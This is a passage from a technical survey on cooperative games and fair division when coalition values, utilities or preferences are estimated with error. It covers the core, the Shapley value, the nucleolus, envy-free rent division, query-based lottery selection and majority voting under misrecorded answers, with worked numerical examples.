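A *coalition* is any group S of stakeholders, and its value v(S) is the total benefit its members could produce on their own. The coalition N of all n stakeholders produces v(N). Benefits are measured in a common unit and, like money, can be shared among members in any proportions. A division x gives stakeholder i an amount x_i, and these amounts add up to v(N). Let x(S) be the total amount that the members of S receive. The *core* is the set of divisions with x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so no coalition could get more by acting alone.

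Most coalitions never act alone, so their values are as hard to estimate as the disagreement point. In this section, δ is the largest error in any coalition's estimated value v̂(S). δ can be much larger than the error in one person's utility. For example, if v(S) is the highest total utility that a coalition's ten members could reach, and each member's estimated utility is off by up to 0.01, v̂(S) can be off by 0.1.

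### An error that empties the core

Suppose three stakeholders can produce 1 together, any two of them can produce 2/3, and one alone produces nothing. The equal split is the only division in the core. It gives each pair exactly the 2/3 they could produce on their own, while any other division gives someone more than 1/3 and so leaves the other two with less than 2/3.

Suppose the system overestimates every pair's value by η. Each stakeholder belongs to two pairs, so the payments to the three pairs always add up to 2, but keeping every pair from leaving now appears to require 2 + 3η. **The estimated core is therefore empty for any η > 0.** Yet the equal split gives each pair only η less than its estimated value.

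Bondareva and Shapley discovered the general condition for a nonempty core, which Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) give in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*. Suppose people divide their time among coalitions, and a coalition that operates for a fraction of the time produces that fraction of its value. The core is nonempty exactly when no timetable that keeps everyone fully occupied produces more than v(N). In the example, each pair can operate half the time and produce 1/3, for a total of 1. That equals v(N), so even a small error in the estimated values could make the core appear empty.

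Underestimates do less damage. If the system underestimates each pair's value by 0.01, the estimated core contains every division that gives nobody more than about 0.343. In general, the core changes continuously with the coalition values as long as it stays nonempty, because it is the solution set of linear inequalities and only their constants change.

### Accepting a small shortfall

The usual repair is the *ε-core*, the set of divisions that leave every coalition S at most ε short of v(S), so x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε. The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε that makes it nonempty. In the example with overestimated pairs, that ε is η, and the least core is the equal split.

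**A division in the core of the estimates leaves each coalition at most δ short of its true value**, because

x(S) ≥ v̂(S) ≥ v(S) − δ.

Most earlier guarantees allowed an error of 2δ because they compared two estimates. Here the payments are known exactly and only the coalition's value is estimated. If people receive benefits in kind, the system must also estimate what those benefits are worth, which adds further error.

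When the estimated core is empty, the system can choose from the estimated least core. Let e* be the smallest achievable shortfall under the true values. The chosen division leaves no coalition more than e* + 2δ short of its true value, by the same argument as for the general bound on welfare loss.

If e* is negative, some division gives every coalition more than it could get alone. The system can then aim for exact stability by adding δ to every coalition's estimated value before looking for a core division. Any division it finds is in the true core, and such a division exists whenever e* is −2δ or lower. In the three-party example e* is 0, so adding δ rules out every division even when the estimates are exactly right.

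### When the total is uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the system knows v(N) exactly. Suppose instead that it promises payments from the estimated core, and the total turns out to be δ_N lower than expected. If everyone takes an equal cut, a coalition with s members loses sδ_N/n, and its shortfall is at most δ + sδ_N/n. In the three-party example, a total of 0.97 instead of 1 reduces each stakeholder's payment by 0.01 and leaves each pair 0.02 short. If one stakeholder bears the whole loss, the two pairs that include them are each 0.03 short.

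It therefore helps to agree in advance on who bears the risk. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe a two-step approach by Charnes and Granot from the 1970s, in which people are first promised payments, which are adjusted once the total is known. Granot's simplest rule keeps the payments in the same ratios as the promises. A later model by Suijs, Borm and colleagues divides the expected total in one set of proportions and any deviation from it in another, so people who mind risk less can bear more of it.

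### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* pays stakeholders according to what they contribute. If stakeholders join a coalition one at a time, each person's contribution is the coalition's value just after they join minus its value just before. Their Shapley payment is the average of these contributions over all possible joining orders.

If every estimated value, including v(N), is off by at most δ, each contribution is off by at most 2δ because it is the difference between two values. A Shapley payment is an average of these contributions, so **each payment is also off by at most 2δ**, however many stakeholders there are. An error of δ_N in v(N) alone changes every payment by δ_N/n, because v(N) affects a stakeholder's contribution only when they join last, which happens in 1/n of the orders.

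However, the Shapley value need not lie in the core. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, use a three-player game in which the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 20, 30 and 40, single players are worth nothing, and all three together are worth 42. Raising that total to 48 makes the core nonempty, since it then contains (6, 16, 26). The Shapley value is (11, 16, 21), which gives players 2 and 3 only 37 together when they could make 40 by leaving. This shortfall of 3 doesn't come from estimation error, so better data won't reduce it.

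The conflict disappears in *convex games*, where a person adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one within it. Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* that the Shapley value is then at the center of the core.

*If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) argues for the least core over the Shapley value when dividing credit among the data suppliers or input features of a machine learning model. It cites behavioral studies in which the core predicted how people divide payments in markets better than the Shapley value did. If ties within the least core go to the most equal division, the result satisfies all the standard Shapley axioms except linearity, which Yan and Procaccia doubt is essential. Linearity helps when estimates are noisy, though, because the error in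 the payments is the Shapley value of the errors in the coalitions' estimated values. Errors that average zero therefore leave the payments correct on average. Such errors tend to raise the estimated least-core shortfall, because it depends on the coalitions that look most demanding.

### The nucleolus

The least core can contain many divisions. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects one of them. The *surplus* of coalition S is x(S) − v(S). The nucleolus makes the lowest surplus as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on, so it is in effect leximin applied to coalitions instead of individuals.

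In the game with a total of 42, an equal split gives everyone 14. The worst-treated coalition is {2, 3}, which gets 28 and could make 40, a surplus of −12. Moving 10 from stakeholder 1 to stakeholder 2 doesn't help, because {1, 3} then has a surplus of −12. Moving the 10 to stakeholder 3 instead gives the nucleolus, (4, 14, 24), where every pair has a surplus of −2. No division can do better for the worst-treated pair, since the three pairs' surpluses always add up to −6.

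| Total | Nucleolus | Surplus of each pair | Shapley value | Surplus of {2, 3} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | (4, 14, 24) | −2 | (9, 14, 19) | −7 |
| 48 | (6, 16, 26) | 2 | (11, 16, 21) | −3 |

The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty. Iñarra and colleagues also prove that it is unique. If two different divisions had the same best list of sorted surpluses, the division halfway between them would have a better list, which is a contradiction.

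### Why the nucleolus doesn't jump

*The nucleolus of large majority games* credits Schmeidler's article with proving that the nucleolus is continuous in the coalition values. Leximin, by contrast, can jump when an arbitrarily small error makes an indifferent person appear to have a preference.

An error in v(S), the estimated value of coalition S, changes the surplus of S by the same amount under every division. Each coalition therefore still ranks the divisions correctly, and only comparisons between coalitions can be wrong.

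Moving one unit between two stakeholders changes any coalition's surplus by 1, −1 or 0. As a result, any division other than the nucleolus can be improved so that a worse-treated coalition gains and better-treated coalitions lose at most a fixed multiple of that gain. This multiple depends only on n, whereas under leximin no single multiple works for every problem.

With such a limit, a weighted sum of the sorted surpluses can replace the lexicographic comparison if the weights fall steeply enough from the worst-treated coalition to the best. Sudhölter and Peleg derive this from a 1972 result by Kohlberg and state that the nucleolus is the unique minimizer of a weighted Gini index. (They call it the prenucleolus because the definition doesn't separately require that each person get at least what they could get alone.) Because the weighted sum is continuous, as the estimates improve, any limit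 of the estimated optima must be optimal under the true values. There is only one true optimum, so the estimated optima converge to it.

The nucleolus is continuous, but it is more sensitive than the Shapley value to errors in coalition values. In the game with a total of 42, if the system overestimates the value of {2, 3} by 0.6, stakeholder 1's payment falls by 0.4 under the nucleolus and by 0.2 under the Shapley value. If all three pairs' values can be off by up to δ, a payment can change by as much as 4δ/3 under the nucleolus, twice the maximum under the Shapley value. Raising only the total, v(N), can also lower somebody's payment under the nucleolus, as happens in one nine-player game.

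### The kernel and the bargaining set

The kernel and the bargaining set are broader concepts that judge a division by the complaints stakeholders could make against each other. *Continuity properties of solution concepts for cooperative games* (Lucchetti, Patrone and colleagues, 1987) surveys what was known about the continuity of such concepts. It also derives new results for the kernel, the bargaining set and the least core, among others, and for the core of games in which members can't transfer benefits freely.

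The *kernel* balances each pair of stakeholders i and j. In its simplest form, it requires the lowest surplus among coalitions that include i but not j to equal the lowest surplus among those that include j but not i. An error of δ in the coalition values changes each of these minimums by at most δ, so a division in the estimated kernel is out of balance by at most 2δ under the true values. The kernel is therefore upper semicontinuous.

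The *bargaining set* allows a division that gives a coalition less than it could make on its own, provided every objection can be answered. In the version by Davis and Maschler, stakeholder i objects to stakeholder j by proposing a coalition without j in which every member gains. Stakeholder j answers by proposing a coalition without i that matches i's offer to anyone in both coalitions and gives its other members at least their current shares. In the three-party example, suppose each pair can make 0.677 and the division is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Stakeholder 2 can object to stakeholder 1 by proposing a coalition with stakeholder 3 in which 2 gets 0.335 and 3 gets 0.342. Stakeholder 1 can't match that offer and keep 0.34, because the pair would need 0.682. The same kind of objection defeats every unequal division, so the bargaining set contains only the equal split, even though the core is empty.

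A successful objection depends on a finite number of strict inequalities, which small enough errors can't reverse. If a division truly faces a successful objection, so do all nearby divisions under good enough estimates. The bargaining set is therefore upper semicontinuous too. It is never empty, because it contains the nucleolus.

### Which division is most likely to hold?

A shortfall of δ may be too small for anyone to act on, especially if leaving has other drawbacks. But if people leave over any shortfall, the agreement holds only if there is none. In the three-party example, the equal split gives each pair exactly its estimated value. If the errors in those estimates are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that no pair could do better by leaving is only one in eight.

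*Cooperative Game Solution Concepts that Maximize Stability under Noise* (Li and Conitzer, 2015) studies how to divide a known total to maximize the chance that no coalition wants to leave. If every coalition's error is the same, any division in the least core maximizes this chance, because it gives the coalition closest to leaving the largest possible safety margin.

If the errors are independent, the best choice depends on their distribution. Suppose two stakeholders share 2 and each has an estimated value of 0 alone. The nucleolus gives each 1. If a stakeholder stays with probability 0.5 when their margin over the estimated value is 0, 0.7 when it is 1 and 1 when it is 2, then both stay with probability 0.49 under the equal division and 0.5 when one of them gets everything. Li and Conitzer prove that no single distribution of independent errors with a positive density anywhere makes the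 nucleolus optimal in every game. It becomes optimal only in a limit where large errors become extremely rare compared with small ones.

They also consider errors proportional to a coalition's value. A coalition that receives a billion is unlikely to leave for another 100, but one that receives 100 probably will. When the percentage error is the same for every coalition, the best division maximizes the smallest ratio of a coalition's payment to its estimated value, rather than the smallest difference between them.

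### Learning coalition values from samples

With 20 stakeholders there are about a million coalitions, too many to study one by one. Yan and Procaccia show that the least core needs only a random sample of them. To find a division that leaves at most a fraction θ of coalitions more than e* short, with probability at least 1 − Δ, it is enough to sample a number of coalitions proportional to

(n + log(1/Δ))/θ².

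If the division may miss by a further ε, the number can grow with log n instead of n, but it then depends on ε and on the ratio of the largest to the smallest coalition value.

The fraction θ does not show which coalitions the guarantee fails for, and these may be the ones that matter most. Individuals and pairs make up only 210 of the million coalitions, or 0.02%, so a guarantee for 95% of coalitions could fail for all 210. However, the system can choose a sampling distribution that gives more weight to groups that might actually leave.

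Sampling works much less well for the nucleolus. Yan and Procaccia prove that the number of samples needed even to approximate most coalitions' surpluses under the nucleolus can grow in proportion to 2^(n/3), doubling with every three additional stakeholders. The continuity of the nucleolus doesn't help, because it limits the error only when every coalition's value is nearly right, and a sample leaves most values unknown.

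Tran and colleagues study a harder problem: finding a division in the exact core of the expected values when each query returns a noisy value for a single coalition. They assume that the total is known and that values lie between 0 and 1. If the core has no interior within the set of possible divisions, no algorithm can guarantee success with more than 80% confidence from a finite number of samples. Two games can look almost identical in the data and still have cores that don't overlap. This result applies to the three-party example because its core is a single point.

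The same paper has a positive result for strictly convex games, where a person's contribution is larger by at least a fixed amount ς when they join a larger coalition. If people join one at a time, in any order, paying each person what they add gives a corner of the core. With n stakeholders, the algorithm estimates n corners and averages them, stopping once the estimates are precise enough to ensure that the average lies in the true core. The number of samples is at most proportional to n^15/ς⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten stakeholders and ς = 0.01, n^15/ς⁴ is 10^23. Under an extra condition on how spread out the corners are, n^5 replaces n^15, and in simulations with up to ten stakeholders the number of samples grew at nearly that rate.

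Near-stability requires far fewer samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,450 samples for each of the 1,022 coalitions smaller than the full group of ten, 2.5 million in total, put every estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 99% confidence. Any division in the estimated core then leaves each coalition at most 0.05 short of what it could get on its own. The method doesn't require the game to be convex, but it is impractical for large groups because it samples every coalition.

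Some researchers build the safety margin into the definition of stability. *Robust Stable Payoff Distribution in Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2014) redefines stability for coalition values that are inexact because of estimation errors. Pantazis, Franci and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games*, consider all probability distributions within a chosen distance of each coalition's data. They require that the coalition receive at least its highest expected value under any of these distributions. If the total is known, the samples are independent and extreme values are rare, they can calculate the probability that every division meeting this requirement is in the core of the true expected values. If each coalition's value also varies smoothly with the uncertain quantity, and the distance shrinks at a suitable rate as data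 accumulate, the set of divisions that meet the requirement converges to the true core.

The guarantee has to hold for every coalition at once, so with ten stakeholders, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.995% for each coalition. In a three-player simulation run 500 times, a margin of 0.3 kept the robust values above the true ones in every run with ten or more samples. With a margin of 0.03, some runs failed even with 500 samples. But a larger margin also makes it more likely that no division passes, and the theorems assume that at least one does.

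Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023), in *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, drop that assumption in part of their work. Each stakeholder has private data, and they look for a division that no coalition will want to leave when a new value is drawn, not just on average. A coalition must receive at least the highest value that any of its members has observed for it. If no division achieves this, their method relaxes the requirement for some observations, keeping the total relaxation as small as possible. The bound on the risk that a coalition will want to leave depends on how many observations needed this relaxation.

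## Guarantees to each stakeholder: acceptable minimums and freedom from envy

The core protects coalitions. Other criteria set a condition for every individual, whether or not that person could gain by leaving.

| Guarantee | Condition for stakeholder i |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptable minimum | i's utility is at least τ_i, the least that i will accept |
| Proportional share | i values their own share at no less than 1/n of the whole |
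| Envy-freeness | i values their own share at least as much as anyone else's |

None of these conditions compares one person's utility with another's. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to audit for envy instead of for equal satisfaction.

All three conditions are weak inequalities, so they are upper semicontinuous when utilities are continuous. Suppose the k-th estimate has error δ_k, option x_k meets stakeholder i's minimum τ_i under that estimate, and the options converge to x as the errors shrink to zero. Stakeholder i's true utility from x_k is at least τ_i − δ_k, so by continuity their true utility from x is at least τ_i. The same argument applies to the other two conditions.

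If each estimate is off by at most δ, an option that appears to meet a known minimum falls short of it by at most δ. An option that appears envy-free leaves true envy of at most 2δ, because envy compares two estimates. For proportional shares, the shortfall is at most δ(1 + 1/n), because each share is 1/n of the whole, whose estimated value may also be off by δ.

Here δ is the error for a whole share, and errors on single items add up. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide m indivisible items among n people when each estimated value is off by at most e. If people take turns picking the item with their highest estimated value, nobody's envy exceeds 2e⌈m/n⌉ + b, where b is the most that one item can be worth. No deterministic method can guarantee less than 2em/n. With 100 items, five people, e = 0.01 and b = 1, the upper bound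 is 1.4 and the lower bound is 0.4. Taking turns also suits comparison data, which determine each person's item values only up to an unknown constant. Everyone gets almost the same number of items, so the upper bound holds even if all of someone's estimates are too low by the same unknown amount.

### Tight conditions

If an option is estimated to give someone exactly their minimum, even a slight overestimate means that it actually gives them less. Rules that maximize something else subject to these conditions often pick such options, because the best choice tends to be one that only just meets a condition.

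*Robust Rent Division* (Peters, Procaccia and Zhu, 2022) gives an example from Spliddit, a fair division website. Three roommates share a rent of $1,000, and each person's utility is the value they place on their room minus its price. Alice gets room 1, Bob room 2 and Charlie room 3.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's value | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Bob's value | 300 | 700 | 0 |
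| Charlie's value | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Spliddit's prices | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Prices with the largest margin | 200 | 450 | 350 |

Spliddit chooses the envy-free solution that maximizes the lowest utility anyone gets, which here gives everyone 200. But Bob would also get 200 from Alice's room at Alice's price. If he finds a defect that makes his own room worth only 600 to him, he envies Alice by 100. *Robust Rental Harmony* (Critch, 2015) made the same complaint about rent-division apps and offered one whose solutions stay as far from envy as possible.

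### Asking for more than the minimum

The remedy is a safety margin, which works as it did for the core. If the system requires an estimated utility of at least τ_i + δ for everyone, any option that passes gives each stakeholder a true utility of at least τ_i. However, an option is certain to pass only if each stakeholder's true utility is at least τ_i + 2δ.

Suppose option A is worth (1, 0) to two stakeholders and option B is worth (0, 1), so a lottery that picks A with probability p is worth (p, 1 − p). Each stakeholder's minimum is 0.4, and utility estimates can be off by at most δ = 0.05. If the system overestimates the first stakeholder's utility by 0.05 and uses no margin, it may pick p = 0.35, because it estimates that stakeholder's utility at 0.40 when the true value is 0.35. With a margin of δ, it requires an estimate of at least 0.45 for each stakeholder, which rules out any p below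 0.40. A coin flip gives both stakeholders 0.5, so their estimates are always at least 0.45 and it passes.

If both minimums are raised to 0.48, the coin flip is still acceptable, but the margin requires 0.53 for each stakeholder. With accurate estimates, the two utilities add up to only 1, so no lottery passes. This result doesn't show whether the minimums conflict or the estimates are too coarse. The coin flip is guaranteed to pass only if δ is at most 0.01.

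Guaranteeing freedom from envy requires a margin of 2δ. At the prices in the last row of the rent table, everyone prefers their own room by at least $150, so the prices remain envy-free even if every valuation is off by up to $75. No prices can achieve a larger minimum margin. When Alice's margin over Bob's room is added to Bob's margin over Alice's, the prices cancel and the sum is $300, the total value that would be lost if they swapped rooms, so one of the two margins is at most $150. If two people value every room identically, swapping their rooms loses no value, so no positive margin is possible. Securing the $150 margin also lowers Alice's utility from 200 to 100.

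Peters and colleagues simulated random errors of up to 9% in 1,000 real Spliddit cases. They found that allocations from a refinement of this rule stayed envy-free much more often than those from Spliddit's own rule.

Differences in taste also help when there are many items. Dang and colleagues assume that the items' values are random draws and that no two people's values are proportional. With high probability, some allocation then makes everyone prefer their own share to anyone else's by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of items, so small enough errors per item don't prevent exact envy-freeness.

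Finding such an allocation takes many queries when the margin is small. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) studies two people and m items with values between 0 and 1. A simple method queries every item equally often. With ten items, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the paper's bound for this method is 214 queries per item when the best allocation has a margin Δ of 1, and about 21,400 when Δ = 0.1. A better method needs a total number of queries roughly proportional to m^2.5/Δ², unless Δ is very small, and no method can do substantially better. The number of queries needed grows without limit as Δ approaches zero.

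### More stakeholders, more accurate estimates

Often only the typical size of the estimation errors is known, so the system can't guarantee that every condition holds. If the estimates put ten people exactly at their minimums and the errors are independent and symmetric, each person has an even chance of getting at least their minimum, and the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. The strong Pareto test fails for the same reason when ten stakeholders are indifferent.

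A margin helps, but it has to grow with the number of people. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that nobody's utility is overestimated by more than two standard deviations is 79% for ten people and 10% for 100. For three standard deviations, the chances are 99% and 87%.

To be 95% sure that every condition holds, the system can divide the 5% risk equally among the conditions. With n stakeholders, there are n conditions for acceptable minimums and n(n − 1) for envy-freeness, since each stakeholder compares their share with everyone else's. The table shows how accurate each estimate must be for a margin of 0.1 to be enough.

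| Stakeholders | Largest standard deviation for minimums | Largest standard deviation for envy-freeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

Going from ten stakeholders to 1,000 requires about 2.3 times as many answers per estimate for minimums and 2.7 times as many for envy-freeness. The increase per estimate is modest, but envy-freeness also requires each person to evaluate 999 other shares instead of nine. These figures are for a single option fixed in advance, and searching a menu of options requires more accurate estimates.

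Do and colleagues study this problem in recommender systems, where each user's share is a stream of recommendations. Their audit sometimes shows a user recommendations meant for someone else and records the response. It can't certify in a bounded time that a user has no envy at all, because no finite sample separates an exact tie from slight envy. They therefore stop the audit once they are confident either that the user envies someone or that no envy exceeds a tolerance ε. The true difference in value between another user's recommendations and the user's own is always at least ε/2 away from either 0 or ε, which limits how long the audit can take.

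They also drop the requirement that everyone pass. Suppose it is enough that at least 90% of users each envy no more than 10% of the others by more than ε. An audit with 95% confidence then needs only 41 randomly chosen users and 75 comparisons for each, however many users the system has. But up to a tenth of users may have no protection, and the audit doesn't identify them.

An allocation can have a high chance of producing no envy and still produce envy on average. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes an allocation of uncertain items in which Tina envies Sam when they receive the items, but with probability 0.99 there is no envy once the values are known. This can happen when Sam's share has a small chance of being extremely valuable.

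### Finding a lottery that everyone accepts

A system can also ask people whether they accept a proposal instead of estimating their utilities. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how many questions this takes. In its motivating example, an AI system goes into use only if every reviewer approves, and the proposal might be a lottery that sends 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one.

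Each of n stakeholders has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of m options, and a minimum acceptable expected utility τ_i. The system knows none of these values. In each query, it shows one stakeholder a lottery over the options, and the stakeholder accepts if the lottery's expected utility is at least τ_i. The system must find a lottery that everyone accepts or correctly report that none exists.

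| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Utility of the lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

In this example from the paper, each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but everyone accepts the lottery. The lottery's smallest margin is 0.02, and no other lottery on this menu has a margin above 0.03.

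To learn what one stakeholder accepts, the system first asks about each option separately. It then asks about random mixtures of a rejected option and an accepted one, using binary search to find the probability at which the answer changes. At most m − 1 of these probabilities determine everything the stakeholder would accept. If utilities and minimums are multiples of a small step ε, the number of queries is proportional to m log(1/ε).

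The system doesn't have to do this for everyone. It can propose a lottery that satisfies the stakeholders it has already learned about, ask the others, and study only the first one who refuses before proposing again. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to

n² + nm log(1/ε).

A randomized version repeatedly studies a small sample of stakeholders and gives those who reject the resulting lottery a higher chance of selection in the next round. Its expected number of queries is at most proportional to

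nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) · m log(1/ε).

With five options and a million stakeholders, m³ log n is about 1,700. Ignoring constant factors, the system therefore studies a few thousand people closely and asks the rest only to judge proposals.

Choo and colleagues also prove that any method that always gives the right answer needs, in the worst case, a number of queries at least proportional to

(n − k) + (k − 1) log(1/ε), where k is the smaller of n and m.

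The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. Even one stakeholder can require a number of queries proportional to m. Guessing correctly who will be hardest to satisfy reduces the number of queries, and the answer is still correct if the guesses are bad.

Sometimes no acceptable lottery exists. In the earlier example with options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), minimums of 0.6 would require p to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. The system then reports failure and, with no further queries, can identify a group of at most m stakeholders whose minimums already conflict. The natural response is to add better options to the menu or ask whether those stakeholders would accept less. Satisfying as many people as possible is computationally much harder, since it is NP-hard even when the system knows all the utilities and minimums.

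The step size ε matters because the minimums may leave only one acceptable lottery. If the two minimums are t and 1 − t, only p = t is acceptable, and no finite number of yes-or-no answers can determine an arbitrary real number exactly. When ε is instead a rounding error in both the utilities and the minimums, a lottery that is acceptable after rounding leaves nobody more than 2ε below their true minimum.

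The algorithms also assume that every answer is correct, and Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work. This is a serious limitation in large groups. If 100 people truly accept a lottery but each gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all 100 say they accept is 37%. Asking everyone three times and using each person's majority answer raises it to 97%. But repeating the question helps much less with people close to their minimum, who may answer almost at random.

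### Guarantees combined with efficiency

Adding a margin to the acceptable minimums can exclude some efficient options. But if one option passes, any other option that looks at least as good for everyone also passes.

Envy is different, because improving one person's share can make someone else envious. Suppose the first stakeholder values their own share at 6.00 and the second's at 5.99, while the second values their own at 9 and the first's at 1. Nobody envies anyone, but the option fails when δ = 0.02, because the first stakeholder's difference of 0.01 is smaller than the required margin of 0.04. The option passes if the system throws away an item from the second share that the first stakeholder values at 0.1 and the second at 5, but the second stakeholder then loses 5 even though nobody was envious to begin with.

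A tolerance avoids this. The system can accept any option with estimated envy of at most 2δ, then pick one for which no other accepted option looks better for everyone. True envy is then at most 4δ. Every truly envy-free option is accepted, so by the argument for ε-weak Pareto optimality, none of them is better for everyone than the chosen one by more than 2δ. On a finite menu with at least one envy-free option, the system can always find such a choice. It can't certify exact envy-freeness together with strong Pareto optimality in the same way, since either can fail when there is a tie.

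Markets give a similar pair of guarantees. In *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions*, Kroer, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2019) give people equal budgets of artificial money and compute prices at which they buy all the items. If the system computes the prices and purchases from estimates, a person's true envy is at most the sum of the errors in their estimated item values. In any alternative that is better for some people and worse for nobody, at least one person gains no more than the sum of their own errors. As with the weak Pareto test, the total gain missed has no such bound.

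Menon and Larson (2020), in *Algorithmic Stability in Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods Among Two Agents*, show how much one person can lose when a rule requires exact efficiency. Two people divide four goods, and each person's values for the goods add up to 1,000.

| Good | First person's true value | First person's report | Second person's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 104 | 105 | 162 |
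| 2 | 273 | 271 | 250 |
| 3 | 186 | 186 | 240 |
| 4 | 437 | 438 | 348 |

Spliddit maximizes the product of the two utilities. With the true values, the first person gets goods 2 and 4, worth 710. With the reported values, which are off by at most 2, that person gets only good 4, worth 437, which is 38% less. Both allocations are Pareto optimal, and in both, any envy disappears if we ignore one good in the other person's share. Menon and Larson prove that no deterministic rule can always meet that weak fairness standard, be even approximately efficient, and give people exactly the same utility after any small mistake that preserves their ranking of the goods.

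Minimizing the largest envy works better in this case. It gives the first person goods 1 and 4 whether it uses the true or the reported values. The second person values their own share at 490 and the other share at 510, so the envy is 20 points out of 1,000. No other allocation is better for one person without being worse for the other.

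## When only rankings are known: unanimity and majority under error

A system may know which of two options each stakeholder prefers but not by how much. The error bound δ then has no meaning, and an error means that a stakeholder's preference is recorded backwards. A few such errors can hide a unanimous preference, but they usually do not overturn a clear majority.

### Unanimity disappears first

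Suppose 100 stakeholders all prefer A to B, and the system misrecords each answer with probability 0.02, independently. The data look unanimous only if all 100 answers are right, which happens with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. With ten stakeholders the figure is 82%, and with 1,000 it is about two in a billion.

The Pareto criteria rule out B only if everyone appears to prefer A, so a single wrong answer is enough for them to permit B even when everyone actually prefers A. With estimated utilities, if an option passed the weak test, no alternative was better for everyone by more than 2δ. Rankings offer no such guarantee, because a wrong answer can hide a preference of any strength.

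One response is to treat at least 95 answers out of 100 for A as unanimity. With a 2% error rate, the answers meet this threshold 98% of the time when everyone prefers A. But they also meet it about 70% of the time when three stakeholders truly prefer B, and the rankings don't show how much those three would lose. Collecting more answers doesn't separate dissent from error unless the error rate is known. For example, 2% of answers favor B if everyone prefers A and the error rate is 2%, and 1.98% do if 1% of people truly prefer B and the error rate is 1%.

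Thresholds can also reject every option, as the small-loss test did. Suppose each option in a cycle of m options loses to the next. Each person's ranking contradicts at least one of these m comparisons, so the average support across them is at most (m − 1)/m. Requiring unanimity therefore never produces a cycle, but a 95% threshold can produce one when there are 20 or more options.

### What errors do to a majority

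Let p be the share of people who prefer A. The system misrecords A's supporters with probability a and B's supporters with probability b. A's expected share of the recorded answers is

r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b,

which we can rearrange as

r − ½ = (1 − a − b)(p − ½) + (b − a)/2.

When the two error rates are equal, the last term is zero. **Equal error rates below 50% shrink a majority's lead but don't reverse it in expectation.** If 55% prefer A and both rates are 20%, A's expected share is 53%. Majority voting therefore usually still picks an option that everyone prefers, even when errors make the data look divided. In the example with 100 stakeholders, A is practically certain to win a majority.

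Unequal error rates can reverse the result. If 55% prefer A and the system misrecords a fifth of their answers but none of the others, A appears to have 44%. This can happen when B is the more familiar option and some of A's supporters choose it out of habit, while B's supporters still answer correctly. In this example, B appears to lead if the error rate among A's supporters is above about 9%.

Given both rates, a system can correct for the errors, since p = (r − b)/(1 − a − b). Here that gives 0.44/0.8 = 0.55. But if the system uses 10% for a when the true rate is 20%, the corrected share is 48.9%, and B still wins. The system can't determine a from the answers alone, so it has to measure it separately, for example by questioning a sample of people more carefully.

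### Why close contests stay unresolved

With 1,000 independent answers and an even split, the standard error of A's share is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3.1 points either way. If 51% of people prefer A and the system records every answer correctly, A leads in the sample only about 73% of the time.

Raising this to 95% takes about 6,800 answers. If only 50.1% prefer A, it takes about 680,000, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. An equal error rate of 20% reduces the lead to 0.6 times its original size, which multiplies the number required by 2.8.

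If the error rates differ by two percentage points, A's recorded share shifts by about one point. When both rates are also small, collecting more answers cannot settle a contest closer than about 51 to 49.

### Chichilnisky's theorem

Majority voting jumps from one option to another when the lead changes sign. With two separate options, any rule that responds to people's preferences must jump somewhere. Even where options and preferences vary gradually, a reasonable rule whose result also varies gradually may be impossible. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, traced this to the shape of the space of preferences. **On some spaces, no rule can be continuous, treat people alike and respect unanimity all at once.** Unanimity here means that if everyone has the same preference, the group has it too.

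A circle is the simplest example. Suppose a town is deciding how to change its spending on parks and roads. Each person prefers some direction of change, such as more for parks and slightly less for roads, and we can represent that direction as an angle between 0° and 360°. The rule must combine everyone's angles into one for the town.

Averaging the angles fails because two people at 1° and 359° want almost the same thing, but their average is 180°, the opposite direction. Adding the directions as arrows works better, but the result jumps when two people nearly oppose each other. If one person is at 0°, moving the other from 179° to 181° changes the result from 89.5° to 270.5°. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, describes a continuous rule that respects unanimity but follows the first person whenever the two disagree completely, so it doesn't treat them alike.

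A proof for two people counts turns around the circle.

1. Hold one person's direction fixed and turn the other's through a full circle. The town's direction ends where it began, so it has made some whole number of turns, k. By continuity, k doesn't depend on where the fixed person points.
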